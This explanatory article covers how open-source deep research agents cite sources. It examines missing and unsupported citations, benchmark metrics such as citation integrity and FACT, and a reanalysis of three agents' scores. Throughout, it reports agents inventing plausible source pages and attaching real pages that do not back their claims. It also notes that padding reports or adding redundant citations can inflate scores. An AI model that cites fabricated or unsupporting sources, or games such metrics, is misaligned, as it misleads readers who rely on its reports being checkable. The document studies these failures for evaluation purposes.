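# Missing and unsupported citations in open-source deep research agents

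## How research agents cite sources, and two ways they fail

A deep research agent is a language-model system that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report in answer to a question. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) dates the first such product to December 2024, when Google added the function to Gemini. OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025, and programmers soon published open-source alternatives. A report can draw on a hundred web pages or more. Few readers will open them all, so the agent adds citations that let readers check the sentences they doubt. Some open-source agents cite almost no sources, and others cite sources that do not support the text.

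OpenAI's (2025) guide to its deep research interface lists four fields for a citation: the character positions where the cited text starts and ends, the source's title, and its web address. None of these fields records whether the page supports the text, so a well-formed citation can still point to a page that doesn't.

### Two meanings of "open-source"

"Open-source" can refer to an agent's code or to the model inside it. The code is the program that sends out prompts, runs searches and passes notes along. It calls a language model, known as the backbone model, to reason and write. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters. Many agents have open code but use a backbone model that is not open-weight.

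*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists the models inside three agents with public code. In Nvidia's AI-Q, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2 plans and writes the report, while a small open-weight model from Nvidia writes the research notes. MS-Agent, from the developer platform ModelScope, runs on proprietary models of the GPT-5 family. TrajectoryKit uses one small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything. Benchmark authors generally call an agent open-source if its code is public, even if its models are proprietary. For example, *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, classifies one agent that runs on GPT-5 and another that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 as open-source. When an "open-source agent" cites badly, the cause may be the public code, a company's closed model, or how the two work together.

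### From a question to a cited report

In an invented example, a research agent is asked whether free buses have reduced car traffic in small European towns. Its report includes the sentence "Bus trips in Veldmark rose 18 percent in the year after the town abolished fares." The figure comes from a web page of the town's transport office. The reader can check the sentence only if the agent keeps an identifier for that page with the figure at every step from the search engine to the finished report.

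The agent starts with a plan. In LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), an open-source agent whose users choose their own models, one model condenses the conversation with the user into a research brief. A supervising agent then splits the brief into sub-topics and gives each to a sub-agent. The agent has not read any sources yet, so any claim about Veldmark in the plan comes from the model's training and has no source to cite. AI-Q's planner does search the web, but it is designed to write a plan without citations. The agent that writes the report later receives this plan, so it can be given facts with no source attached.

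The agent then runs a search, which returns titles, short snippets and web addresses. The address is the first identifier for each source. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Alibaba in which a model chooses which addresses to open based only on the titles and snippets. Some search services also return an answer that combines all the pages found for a query. If the agent takes a figure from that answer, it has no record of which page contained it.

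When research agents read sources, they mostly compress them. WebWeaver often goes through more than 100 pages for one question, far more text than a model handles well at once. For each page, a model writes a short summary to guide the next searches. It also extracts quotations and data points, which go into a store called a memory bank. The "18 percent" figure is now stored under an ID, which replaces the page's address. LangChain's sub-agents compress their sources more. Each one finishes by writing an answer to its sub-question, with citations, and sends only this answer to the supervisor, because the raw pages would be too much text for the supervisor to handle. The model that writes the report therefore receives the Veldmark figure only in the sub-agent's wording.

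Notes also add more identifiers to keep track of. In AI-Q, each research note numbers its own references, so [3] in the note on Veldmark and [3] in the note on parking fees refer to different pages. The orchestrator, the main agent that assembles the report, must renumber them without mixing them up. MS-Agent's intermediate texts cite notes instead of pages, using markers like "Note: 02e74b", and each note contains a list of web addresses. Where two sources disagree, MS-Agent may cite a record of the conflict, which points to notes, which point to pages. Hirsch and colleagues observe that a note marker means nothing to readers of the final report, so the orchestrator has to replace each one with a web address before it finishes.

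The agent then writes the report. WebWeaver does this one section at a time, using an outline in which its planner has already listed the evidence IDs for each section. The writer fetches the entries for one section, writes it, and clears them from its working text before starting the next. LangChain's agent writes the whole report from the collected findings in a single model call, because an earlier version that had sub-agents write sections in parallel produced disjointed reports.

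In either design, the model adds the citation marker after the sentence in response to a prompt. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent* (2025) describes getting inline citations by prompting the model to link statements to documents. The writing prompt in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) is stricter. It gives the model numbered pieces of evidence, allows it to cite only those, and forbids invented sources and numbers. A model can still break these rules. Ordinary code can catch a citation number that is not on the list, but checking whether entry 7 contains the 18 percent figure is harder because a person or a model has to read the entry.

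The last step is to turn markers into links. TrajectoryKit's program looks up each number in the source list at the end of the report and replaces it with the address listed there. Anthropic's proprietary research system adds citations differently. *How we built our multi-agent research system* says that the lead agent first completes the research, and a separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Markers therefore don't have to be carried through most of the earlier steps, but the citing agent presumably has to find sources for sentences that are already written. If the figure came from the model's memory or changed slightly during writing, the best match may be a page that is about Veldmark's buses but doesn't support the figure.

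Hirsch and colleagues compare the whole process to a game of telephone, in which each agent passes on a version of what it received. Anthropic uses the same comparison, and recommends that sub-agents save their work to files and pass on a reference to the file, so the lead agent does not have to restate the work. Citations can fail in two ways at each handoff. An agent can pass on a claim without its source identifier, or it can change the claim and keep the identifier.

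### Five outcomes for one sentence

Suppose the finished report includes the sentence about Veldmark. We can judge the sentence by which source, if any, the agent cited for it, and by whether it matches what happened in Veldmark.

| Outcome | In the example | Citation present? | Does a source back the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | The link leads to the transport office's page, which gives the 18 percent | Yes | Yes | Probably |
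| Cited but unsupported | The link leads to the council's announcement of free fares, written before they began | Yes | No | Open |
| Cited to a fabricated page | The link names a "Veldmark Mobility Survey" that never existed | In form only | No | Open |
| Uncited but true | No link; trips did rise 18 percent | No | Nothing to check | Yes |
| Uncited and false | No link; trips rose 8 percent | No | Nothing to check | No |

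The last three columns cover different properties. A claim is attributed if it has a citation, supported if the cited page backs it up, and true if it matches the world, which no citation can guarantee. Even the first row is marked only "probably" true, because the transport office may have miscounted or corrected its figure a year later, in which case the sentence would be wrong despite being cited and supported. Ben Avraham and colleagues stress this distinction and score factuality separately, by searching for evidence for and against a claim regardless of its citation.

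A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. A reader who opens the link can see that the council's announcement doesn't back the 18 percent figure, but not whether trips rose by that much. Finding a claim unsupported is therefore a much weaker result than finding it false. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two in a related field, papers that AI agents write about their own experiments. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the team's automatic checker had failed to verify.

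The errors in the second and third rows have different origins, although they look alike and are easy to lump together as hallucinations. The council's announcement is a real document that the agent found and attached to the wrong sentence. The survey is a plausible invention, and *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) points out that language models are very good at producing references that look right. An invented page is easier to catch, at least in principle, because the agent's log lists the addresses it retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues use such logs to discard invented addresses before they judge anything else. Checking the log would not catch the misplaced announcement, because the agent did retrieve it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between numbers that an agent never produced and numbers that it produced in a different experiment, and argue that the two need different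 remedies.

### Where these distinctions come from

Two earlier studies supplied most of the concepts. Both are history by now, and neither tested a deep research agent.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) defines a single standard, "attributable to identified sources", for deciding whether generated text stays within its source. The research covered systems that answered a question or summarized an article from a given text. In the definition's simplest form, a sentence *s* meets the standard if the system supplies some part *P* of a body of documents along with it, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*."

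Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (in February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (in November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test, although the paragraph never gives his age at the time. A sentence can rely on simple arithmetic, but it fails if it is worded misleadingly, loses important context or changes a small detail. If the Veldmark page gave 18 percent for weekday trips only, the sentence about all bus trips would fail.

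The definition also covers sentences that depend on context, as most sentences in a long report do. "He was 25 years old" cannot be judged without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to, so the test applies to the sentence's full meaning in context. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly do not judge whether a statement is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other methods. They use "attribution" mainly to mean support, whereas "claim attribution" in *DREAM* is only the share of checkable claims that carry a citation.

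Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied this test to four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). They sent each engine 1,450 queries in February and March 2023 and had 34 people judge the results. They required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that people found most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that engines copying closely from their sources cited accurately but often copied irrelevant text.

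"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which gave no inline citations at the time and would have scored badly for that reason alone. It found that 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported by their citations. The rest either had citations that did not fully support them or had no citation, and the figure does not separate the two.

### The two failures

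The first failure is near-zero attribution, where a report cites sources for almost none of its verifiable claims, the statements that a source could confirm or refute. The Veldmark sentence has no citation, and neither do most of the sentences around it. The agent may well have read the transport office's page and reported it correctly, but either the identifier was lost before it reached the writing model or the model left it out.

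The second failure is the unsupported citation, which points to a real page that does not back the claim. An identifier reached the report, but either it was the wrong one or the claim had changed along the way and no longer matched its source.

A score that counts the sentences properly backed by a citation drops equally for a sentence with no citation and a sentence with a bad one, so two agents can get the same low score for opposite reasons. Ben Avraham and colleagues measure attribution and support separately, then merge them into a score they call citation integrity. The merged score has the same problem, because a very low value on either measure pulls it down.

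## How attribution and support are measured

To score attribution and support, an evaluator has to turn a report into a list of claims, each with its citations and a verdict. Most benchmarks do this with a program that calls a language model. The program extracts the claims, drops the ones that need no citation, links the rest to their citations, fetches the cited pages and checks whether they support the claims. Benchmarks differ at each step, and some of these differences change the scores a great deal.

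### From a report to a list of verdicts

The simplest way to extract claims is to split the text into sentences. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) did this for ALCE, an early benchmark that automatically scored the citations in short answers. In a long report, one sentence often makes several claims. "Bus trips in Veldmark rose 18 percent and car traffic fell 4 percent" makes two, and a page may support only one of them. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert reports, splits such sentences into single claims and replaces pronouns with the things they refer to, so that a judge can read each claim on its own. It gives a language model the whole report but has it extract claims from only 20 sentences at a time, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. With the small model GPT-5-mini,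 this method found 91 percent of the claims that people had found in two test reports.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called FACT, in which a model extracts only the statements that come with a web address. FACT therefore does not evaluate uncited statements.

The next step is to drop claims that need no citation. In their study of search engines, Liu and colleagues kept every statement about the outside world, however obvious. Ben Avraham and colleagues have a model remove common knowledge, subjective commentary and remarks about the report itself, such as "The following section discusses...". The remaining claims are the verifiable claims. The choice of filter affects the score. If a report cites 20 of its 40 verifiable claims, its attribution is 50 percent. If the filter also discards 10 of the uncited claims as common knowledge, the same report's attribution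 rises to 67 percent.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tests answers about long documents and counts every sentence in the score. It uses GPT-4o to judge whether each uncited sentence is an opening, a transition, or a summary of or inference from earlier text. Sentences of these kinds get full marks because they need no citation, so padding an answer can raise its score. An answer with ten factual sentences, five of them properly supported, scores 50 percent. Adding ten transitions raises the score to 75 percent.

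The program then links claims to citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, do this without a language model. Their parser reads a report's Markdown, the plain-text codes for headings, links and other formatting. It first removes blocks of computer code, where square brackets could be mistaken for citations, and arranges the remaining text as a tree. It then searches the tree for numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses, and expands a range such as [1-3] into three references. Finally, it merges repeated addresses, splits the text into sentences and attaches the citations to them. Fixed rules make this step reproducible, but they can't establish which part of a sentence the agent meant a citation to support. The instructions to the judge in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore treat the addresses near a claim as candidate sources, not as proof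 that the agent attributed every assertion there to them.

ALCE and LongCite didn't need to fetch sources because they supplied the models with the texts to cite. Research agents, however, cite the live web. FACT fetches the cited pages with Jina Reader, which converts web pages to plain text. Han and colleagues split each page into passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and show the judge only the two most relevant ones. In their test, this lowered the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95, but the judge's accuracy, measured as F1, fell from 91.6 to 87.3. A good citation can look unsupported if the evidence is in a passage the judge isn't shown. The ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark, which *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines, fetches nothing and asks the agents to supply excerpts from their sources. That avoids dead links, but the judge can't check whether the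 rest of the page undercuts the excerpt.

The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim. Gao and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. Newer benchmarks mostly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare the claim with its source. FACT allows two verdicts, "support" and "not support". Onweller and colleagues run three yes-or-no checks: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether it supports the facts. A claim fails the third check if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

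The judge in Ben Avraham and colleagues' framework uses five labels: supported, partially supported, neutral, contradicted and unverifiable. The sentence about an 18 percent rise in Veldmark's bus trips would be supported by a page that gives that figure, might be partially supported by one that gives it for weekdays only, and would be contradicted by one that gives 8 percent. The council's earlier announcement would be neutral. *CompareDR* adds a separate verdict on whether the claim is true. The judge may use other sources for this verdict, but they can't improve the verdict on the original citation.

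### Claim attribution and citation faithfulness

From these verdicts, Ben Avraham and colleagues compute two scores for each report. The first is

claim attribution = cited claims ÷ verifiable claims

The second is

citation faithfulness = (S + 0.5 × P) ÷ (S + P + N + C)

where S, P, N and C are the numbers of cited claims that the judge labels supported, partially supported, neutral and contradicted. A neutral page and a contradicting page lower the score equally. Unverifiable claims do not appear in the formula at all.

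Suppose a report makes 50 verifiable claims and cites 40 of them. The judge finds 20 supported, 8 partially supported, 10 neutral and 2 contradicted. Attribution is 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent, and faithfulness is (20 + 4) ÷ 40, or 60 percent. The framework merges the two as a harmonic mean:

citation integrity = 2 × attribution × faithfulness ÷ (attribution + faithfulness)

This gives 0.69 for the example. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. For 100 percent and 5 percent, it is about 10 percent, while the ordinary average is 52.5 percent. An agent therefore can't make up for bad citations by adding more of them.

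To compute an agent's integrity over a whole benchmark, Ben Avraham and colleagues average attribution and faithfulness separately over all reports, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The result can be higher than the integrity of any single report. Suppose an agent writes one report with attribution of 100 percent and faithfulness of 10 percent, and another with the two values reversed. Each report has an integrity of 0.18, but both averages are 55 percent, so the agent's integrity is 0.55, about three times as high.

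### Recall, precision and effective citations

Citation recall and citation precision are older measures, and their definitions have changed over time. In Gao and colleagues' version, a sentence scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, imply the whole sentence. Otherwise it scores 0. Recall is the average over all sentences. It equals the product of the two scores above, attribution and faithfulness, if each sentence makes one verifiable claim and the judge marks every cited claim as either supported or unsupported.

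Precision scores citations instead of sentences. A citation scores 1 if its sentence is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant if it can't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it just as well without it. Suppose the Veldmark sentence cites the transport office, a newspaper that repeats the office's figure, and the council's announcement. The announcement is irrelevant, so its citation scores 0. The newspaper is redundant, but its citation still scores 1 because people often cite extra sources to add credibility. If the three sources together don't support the whole sentence, all three citations score 0, even if one source supports half of it. *Wyvern* (2026) applies the same definitions to whole reports written by an agent.

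Zhang and colleagues give a partly supported statement 0.5 for recall and count a citation as precise if it supports at least one key point of its statement. ScholarQA-CS2 also accepts partial support for precision but requires full support for recall. Zhang and colleagues combine precision and recall into citation F1, again a harmonic mean. They also record the length of the cited text, because a model could otherwise get a high score by citing the entire document after every sentence. Web citations have a similar weakness, since they usually point to a whole page.

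The choice of definition can affect precision more than recall. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored several models, all since replaced, under both ALCE's definitions and its own. One version of GPT-3.5 had a precision of 39.5 percent under ALCE's definitions and 72.3 percent under the paper's, while its recall rose only from 23.7 to 26.1 percent.

FACT was built for research agents and uses neither recall nor a count of verifiable claims. After extracting pairs of statements and addresses, the model merges pairs in which the same page is cited for the same fact, and then judges each remaining pair. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) writes out the two resulting measures. In words, they are

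citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ distinct pairs, averaged over reports

effective citations = supported pairs, averaged over reports

In Du and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-4o with web search was 88 percent accurate, with fewer than 5 effective citations per report, while Google's research agent was 81 percent accurate, with 111. Accuracy alone would favor GPT-4o, even though its reports gave readers far fewer supported statements to check. But a high count doesn't show that a report is well cited, because 20 effective citations could cover every claim in a short report or only a tenth of the claims in a long one.

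*A Tale of Two Graphs* raises two further objections to FACT. First, an agent can raise its count of effective citations by adding redundant sources. Second, because FACT checks each citation separately, it can penalize a claim that combines several sources. For example, if one page gives Veldmark's bus trips and another gives its car traffic, neither page alone supports a sentence comparing them, but the two together do. ALCE avoids this problem by joining the cited passages before it measures recall.

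Similar names can also refer to different measures. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), "citation coverage" measures how many of the documents required for a question the report cites, not claim attribution, as the name might suggest. An agent could cite all of those documents and still leave most of its claims without a source.

### Two reports with the same score

Suppose reports A and B each make 40 verifiable claims, one per sentence. Report A cites sources for only 2 claims, so its attribution is near zero, but both sources support the claims. Report B cites one source for each claim, but only 2 of the sources support their claims. The other 38 are real, readable pages that the judge labels neutral, so those citations are unsupported.

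| Measure | Defined by | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim attribution | Ben Avraham and colleagues | 5% | 100% |
| Citation faithfulness | Ben Avraham and colleagues | 100% | 5% |
| Citation integrity | Ben Avraham and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Citation recall | Gao and colleagues | 5% | 5% |
| Citation precision | Gao and colleagues | 100% | 5% |
| Citation F1 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.05 |
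| Citation accuracy | Du and colleagues | 100% | 5% |
| Effective citations | Du and colleagues | 2 | 2 |

For A, citation integrity is 2 × 0.05 × 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.095. B has the same attribution and faithfulness values swapped, which doesn't change the result. Recall and effective citations are also the same for both reports, because each has exactly two supported claims. Their citation F1 scores differ, but both are so low that a reader would conclude only that both reports cite badly.

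Precision and citation accuracy differ between the reports, but they make A look perfect. A's citation accuracy is 100 percent even though 38 of its 40 claims have no source. Claim attribution makes B look perfect because it doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the claims.

An evaluator has to report attribution and faithfulness separately. Developers can rank agents by the merged score, but they can't tell from it which of the two failures to fix. The same problem arises in training when developers use citation scores as rewards, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). If the reward were citation integrity, a model would get the same reward for writing A as for writing B.

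Some benchmarks already measure whether claims have citations separately from whether those citations are accurate. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) has a criterion for each. *ReportBench* (2025) found that reports from OpenAI's research agent had on average 88.2 cited statements and 38.9 uncited ones, and that 79 percent of the cited statements matched their sources. These figures imply that about 69 percent of all statements had a citation and about 55 percent had a citation and matched its source.

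### Pages that do not load

If a cited page doesn't load, the evaluator can't tell whether it supports the claim. The page may have moved, a paywall may have blocked the download, or the agent may have invented the address. *CompareDR* has the label "insufficient material" for such cases and instructs the judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

Ben Avraham and colleagues exclude claims labeled "unverifiable" from citation faithfulness, but their description of the metric doesn't say when the judge should use the label. They interpret a high share of unverifiable claims as a sign that the cited sources often can't corroborate the claims, which might cover vague pages as well as missing ones. If the judge uses the label for dead links, a dead link doesn't lower the agent's faithfulness score and still counts as a citation in attribution.

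Scoring that leaves out dead links could rank an agent that made up addresses above one that cited real but irrelevant pages. For example, suppose a report cites a source for each of its 40 claims, and 10 sources support their claims, 10 are neutral and 20 don't load. Leaving out the dead links gives a faithfulness of 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percent, and a citation integrity of 0.67. Counting them as failures gives 25 percent and 0.40. If the 10 neutral pages were dead links too, leaving out dead links would give the report a perfect score, although a reader could confirm only a quarter of its claims.

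Counting every unreadable page as a failure can underestimate support, because a paywalled journal article may still support its claim. Onweller and colleagues record dead and blocked links in a separate score, Link Works. Their program also runs the factual check on every citation, so a page that fails to load presumably fails that check too.

Han and colleagues label unreadable pages "Error" and report the share of references that their program could load. In a sample of 100 claims from reports, human judges found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The other 13 were presumably labeled "Error". The support rate is 94 percent if we exclude those 13 and 82 percent if we count them as failures. Because most of the claims that didn't pass couldn't be checked, an evaluator should report the number of unreadable pages alongside the faithfulness score.

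### Reports without citations

A report with no citations has an attribution of zero. Its faithfulness is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and so is its citation accuracy in FACT. For an agent that cited nothing on two of their benchmarks, Ben Avraham and colleagues mark faithfulness as "N/A" and citation integrity as zero. Zero is a reasonable convention for citation integrity, because the harmonic mean approaches zero as attribution does. A faithfulness of zero would be misleading, because it would suggest that the agent cited sources badly when it didn't cite any.

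How an evaluator scores reports without citations matters most for agents that cite only occasionally. Suppose an agent writes 50 reports, of which 48 have no citations and two have a single, supported citation each. Average faithfulness is 100 percent if the evaluator leaves out the 48 reports and 4 percent if the evaluator counts them as zeros. Ben Avraham and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of tasks but includes no rule for tasks where faithfulness is undefined because the report has no citations.

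*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on data from phones, does state that a measure with a denominator of zero is "not applicable" and that overall rates come from pooled counts instead of averaged percentages. Pooling gives more weight to reports with many citations, which makes sense if we want to know how reliable a typical citation is. If one report has a single, supported citation and another has 99 citations, 33 of them supported, the average of the two percentages is 67 percent, but the pooled figure is 34 percent. In the example with 50 reports, though, pooling still gives 100 percent based on just two citations, which readers would notice only if they could see the number of citations.

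### Which sentences a citation covers

Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph and mean it to cover everything before it. If a paragraph makes eight claims and only the last has a citation, a strict count gives an attribution of 12.5 percent. Onweller and colleagues' parser would give 100 percent because it uses backward attribution, which also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. The way an evaluator links citations to sentences could therefore explain some near-zero attribution scores.

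Han and colleagues solve a different problem, that of a sentence that relies on a citation given earlier. They sort claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Type B claims rely on a cited sentence earlier in the same section, and type C claims on one in a previous section. Type D claims repeat what the report has already said, type E claims need no citation, and type F claims have no source that the evaluator can identify. For types B and C, a language model finds the earlier sentences that the claim depends on, and the program adds their citations to the claim's own. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. In symbols, the citations used to check a sentence s are

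V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ ...

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s itself, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences that it depends on.

Slides presenting *DEER* give an example about solar cells. The first sentence says certain cells exceeded 45 percent efficiency in laboratories, and cites source [1]. The second says "this improvement" comes from layering different semiconductor materials. It has no citation, but it depends on the first sentence, so it inherits [1] and the judge checks it against that source. The third says the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. It doesn't depend on any earlier sentence, so it is a type F claim and the judge does not check it.

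DEER's main support score is the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support, so type F claims don't affect it. They do lower DEER's "evidence coverage", which is the share of all claims that belong to types A, B and C. Repetitions and claims that need no citation also lower evidence coverage, so it is not the same as claim attribution.

Han and colleagues compared back-tracking with a simpler method that collects every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. On 131 type B and C claims, back-tracking's citations overlapped more with the correct ones, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler method found up to 93 percent of the correct citations but also collected many wrong ones. The test covered only claims that the model had already sorted into the right type. The model's F1 score for sorting was about 68 out of 100, so back-tracking is probably less accurate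 in normal use.

Backward attribution extends a citation to the sentences before it, while back-tracking lets a sentence inherit citations from earlier text. In the solar example, backward attribution would leave the second and third sentences uncited. If the agent had instead put [1] after the third sentence, backward attribution would apply it to all three, including the one about hurricanes. The judge would find nothing about hurricanes in [1], so a claim with no source would count as an unsupported citation.

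## A comparison of three open-source agents

In February 2026, Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source research agents and found both missing and unsupported citations. Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research cited sources for almost none of their claims. LangChain's Open Deep Research cited sources for most of its claims, but the sources rarely supported them.

LangChain's agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Hugging Face's Smolagents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba's Tongyi ran on its own, much smaller model. Each agent answered 231 questions. Fifty were the English questions from DeepResearch Bench, which are at PhD level and span 22 fields. Another 80 came from LiveResearchBench and call for recent information. The remaining 101 came from ResearchRubrics, for which experts wrote grading criteria. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the reports. The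 table gives citation integrity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (50) | 14.43 | 2.45 | 0.00 |
| LiveResearchBench (80) | 11.90 | 9.67 | 2.92 |
| ResearchRubrics (101) | 19.81 | 2.03 | 0.00 |
| All 231 | 15.92 | 4.78 | 1.03 |

### Which component was low

Ben Avraham and colleagues plot attribution against faithfulness and give approximate ranges for each agent. LangChain's agent has about 75 to 80 percent attribution and 10 to 20 percent faithfulness, while Smolagents and Tongyi have about 5 to 15 percent attribution and 35 to 55 percent faithfulness. LangChain's low score therefore comes from unsupported citations, and the other two agents' low scores come from missing ones. Tongyi is the extreme case, with no citations on DeepResearch Bench or ResearchRubrics. The paper on DR Tulu, another open research agent,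 also gives Tongyi a citation score of zero.

These ranges don't fit the scores in the table. Even the lowest values in the ranges for Smolagents and Tongyi, 5 and 35 percent, have a harmonic mean of 8.75, well above the two agents' overall scores of 4.78 and 1.03. LangChain's lowest values, 75 and 10 percent, have a harmonic mean of 17.6, also above its overall score of 15.92.

Reversing the formula shows how low the weaker component must have been. If *H* is the citation integrity and *s* is the stronger component, then

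weaker component = H × s ÷ (2 × s − H)

For LangChain on DeepResearch Bench, an attribution of 77.5 percent implies a faithfulness of 14.43 × 77.5 ÷ (155 − 14.43), or about 8 percent. The next table repeats this calculation, using the middle of the published range for each agent's stronger component (77.5 percent for LangChain's attribution, 45 percent for the other agents' faithfulness). The exact choice hardly affects the results. For example, any faithfulness from 35 to 55 percent puts Smolagents' attribution on LiveResearchBench between 5.3 and 5.6 percent.

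| Weaker component | Published range | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's faithfulness | 10–20% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Smolagents' attribution | 5–15% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Tongyi's attribution | 5–15% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |

Only two of the nine values fall within the published ranges. The order of averaging could explain the difference, because the scores would be lower if the program calculated citation integrity for each report and then averaged the results, instead of calculating it from the overall averages. Suppose an agent writes ten reports, nine without citations and one that cites a source for every claim with a faithfulness of 45 percent. Its average attribution is 10 percent. Citation integrity calculated from the overall averages is about 16 if the program ignores the nine undefined faithfulness values, while averaging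 report by report gives about 6. But the paper doesn't describe averaging by report and has no table of the two components, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

If the formula is right, both failures were worse than the ranges suggest, but each agent's low component stays the same. On DeepResearch Bench, Smolagents cited a source for only about one claim in 80. LangChain's agent cited a source for nearly four claims in five, but only about one in twelve of the citations that the judge could assess supported their claims.

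Smolagents' attribution also seems to have been several times higher on LiveResearchBench than on the other two benchmarks, and Tongyi cited sources only on LiveResearchBench. The code and the models were the same for all three benchmarks, so something about the questions must affect how often these agents cite. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't investigate what it is.

The explanation for LangChain's low faithfulness has a weak point. The judge labeled a high proportion of the citations from LangChain's agent and Smolagents "unverifiable". The formula excludes these citations, so they shouldn't have lowered the score. If the program counted them as failures, pages that didn't load might account for part of LangChain's low score.

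The framework also has the judge rate the reputation of each cited site from 1 to 10, and LangChain's agent scored 85 out of 100 on this measure. Its unsupported citations mostly pointed to sites that a reader would have reason to trust, so disreputable sites don't explain the lack of support.

### What the agents' instructions say about citations

LangChain's agent gets detailed instructions to cite sources. A Chinese-language review, *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*, reproduces the prompts of one version, which may differ slightly from the version in the test. When the agent finds a web page, a model shortens it to about 25 to 30 percent of its length and picks out up to five excerpts. The prompt for this step contains nothing about citations. When a sub-agent condenses its findings for the supervisor, the model gets another prompt, with instructions to repeat relevant information verbatim,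 cite each source in the text and list all sources at the end. This prompt also includes a warning not to lose any sources, because a later model has to merge the findings. But much of the text to be repeated verbatim is already a summary from the earlier step.

The prompt for the final report describes citations as "extremely important" and instructs the model to take care to get them right. It also has conflicting instructions about their format. One requires links with the page's title in the text, and another requires numbers that refer to a list at the end. None of these prompts instructs the model to go back to a page and check that it supports the sentence. Such instructions would produce many citations and leave errors in place, which fits the scores, although the test didn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

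The choice of models may matter too. By default, the version in the review uses GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to summarize web pages and the larger GPT-4.1 to write the report. Ben Avraham and colleagues name GPT-5 as the backbone but don't say whether the agent used it for every task. If GPT-5 did only the research and writing, it was citing pages it had received mainly as summaries from a much weaker model.

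LangChain's current guide, *Build a deep research agent*, describes a newer agent with different code. The agent's search tool returns full web pages instead of summaries, and each web address keeps a single citation number across the findings of all sub-agents. Before finishing, the main agent rereads the user's question and confirms that the report answers it "with proper citations and structure".

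These changes remove one round of summarizing and make it harder to mix up two sources with the same number. Some compression remains because sub-agents still write up their findings for the main agent. The final check compares the report with the question, not with the sources, so it wouldn't catch an unsupported citation. The new rules probably weren't a response to the test, because *deepagents quickstarts*, a copy of the newer agent's code with screenshots from November 2025, already contains them. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the older agent, so we can't tell from their scores whether the newer one cites better.

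Smolagents Open Deep Research began with a different goal, which was to score well on GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Hugging Face built the agent in 24 hours and announced a score of 55 percent. The announcement, *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), also uses benchmark performance to make the case for such agents, saying that it can rise by up to 60 points when a model works inside an agent framework. *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* (2025) shows how to run the agent on a GAIA question. A manager agent writes code to do its work and passes browsing tasks to a second agent, which reads web pages as text. An agent can get full marks on GAIA without citing anything, so this goal gave the developers little reason to carry web addresses through to the answer.

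Tongyi may have a similar history. According to IBM's *Deep research on a dime*, Tongyi's model has 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active at a time, and equals or beats typical research agents on several benchmarks. The one benchmark IBM names, Humanity's Last Exam, also consists of questions with definite answers.

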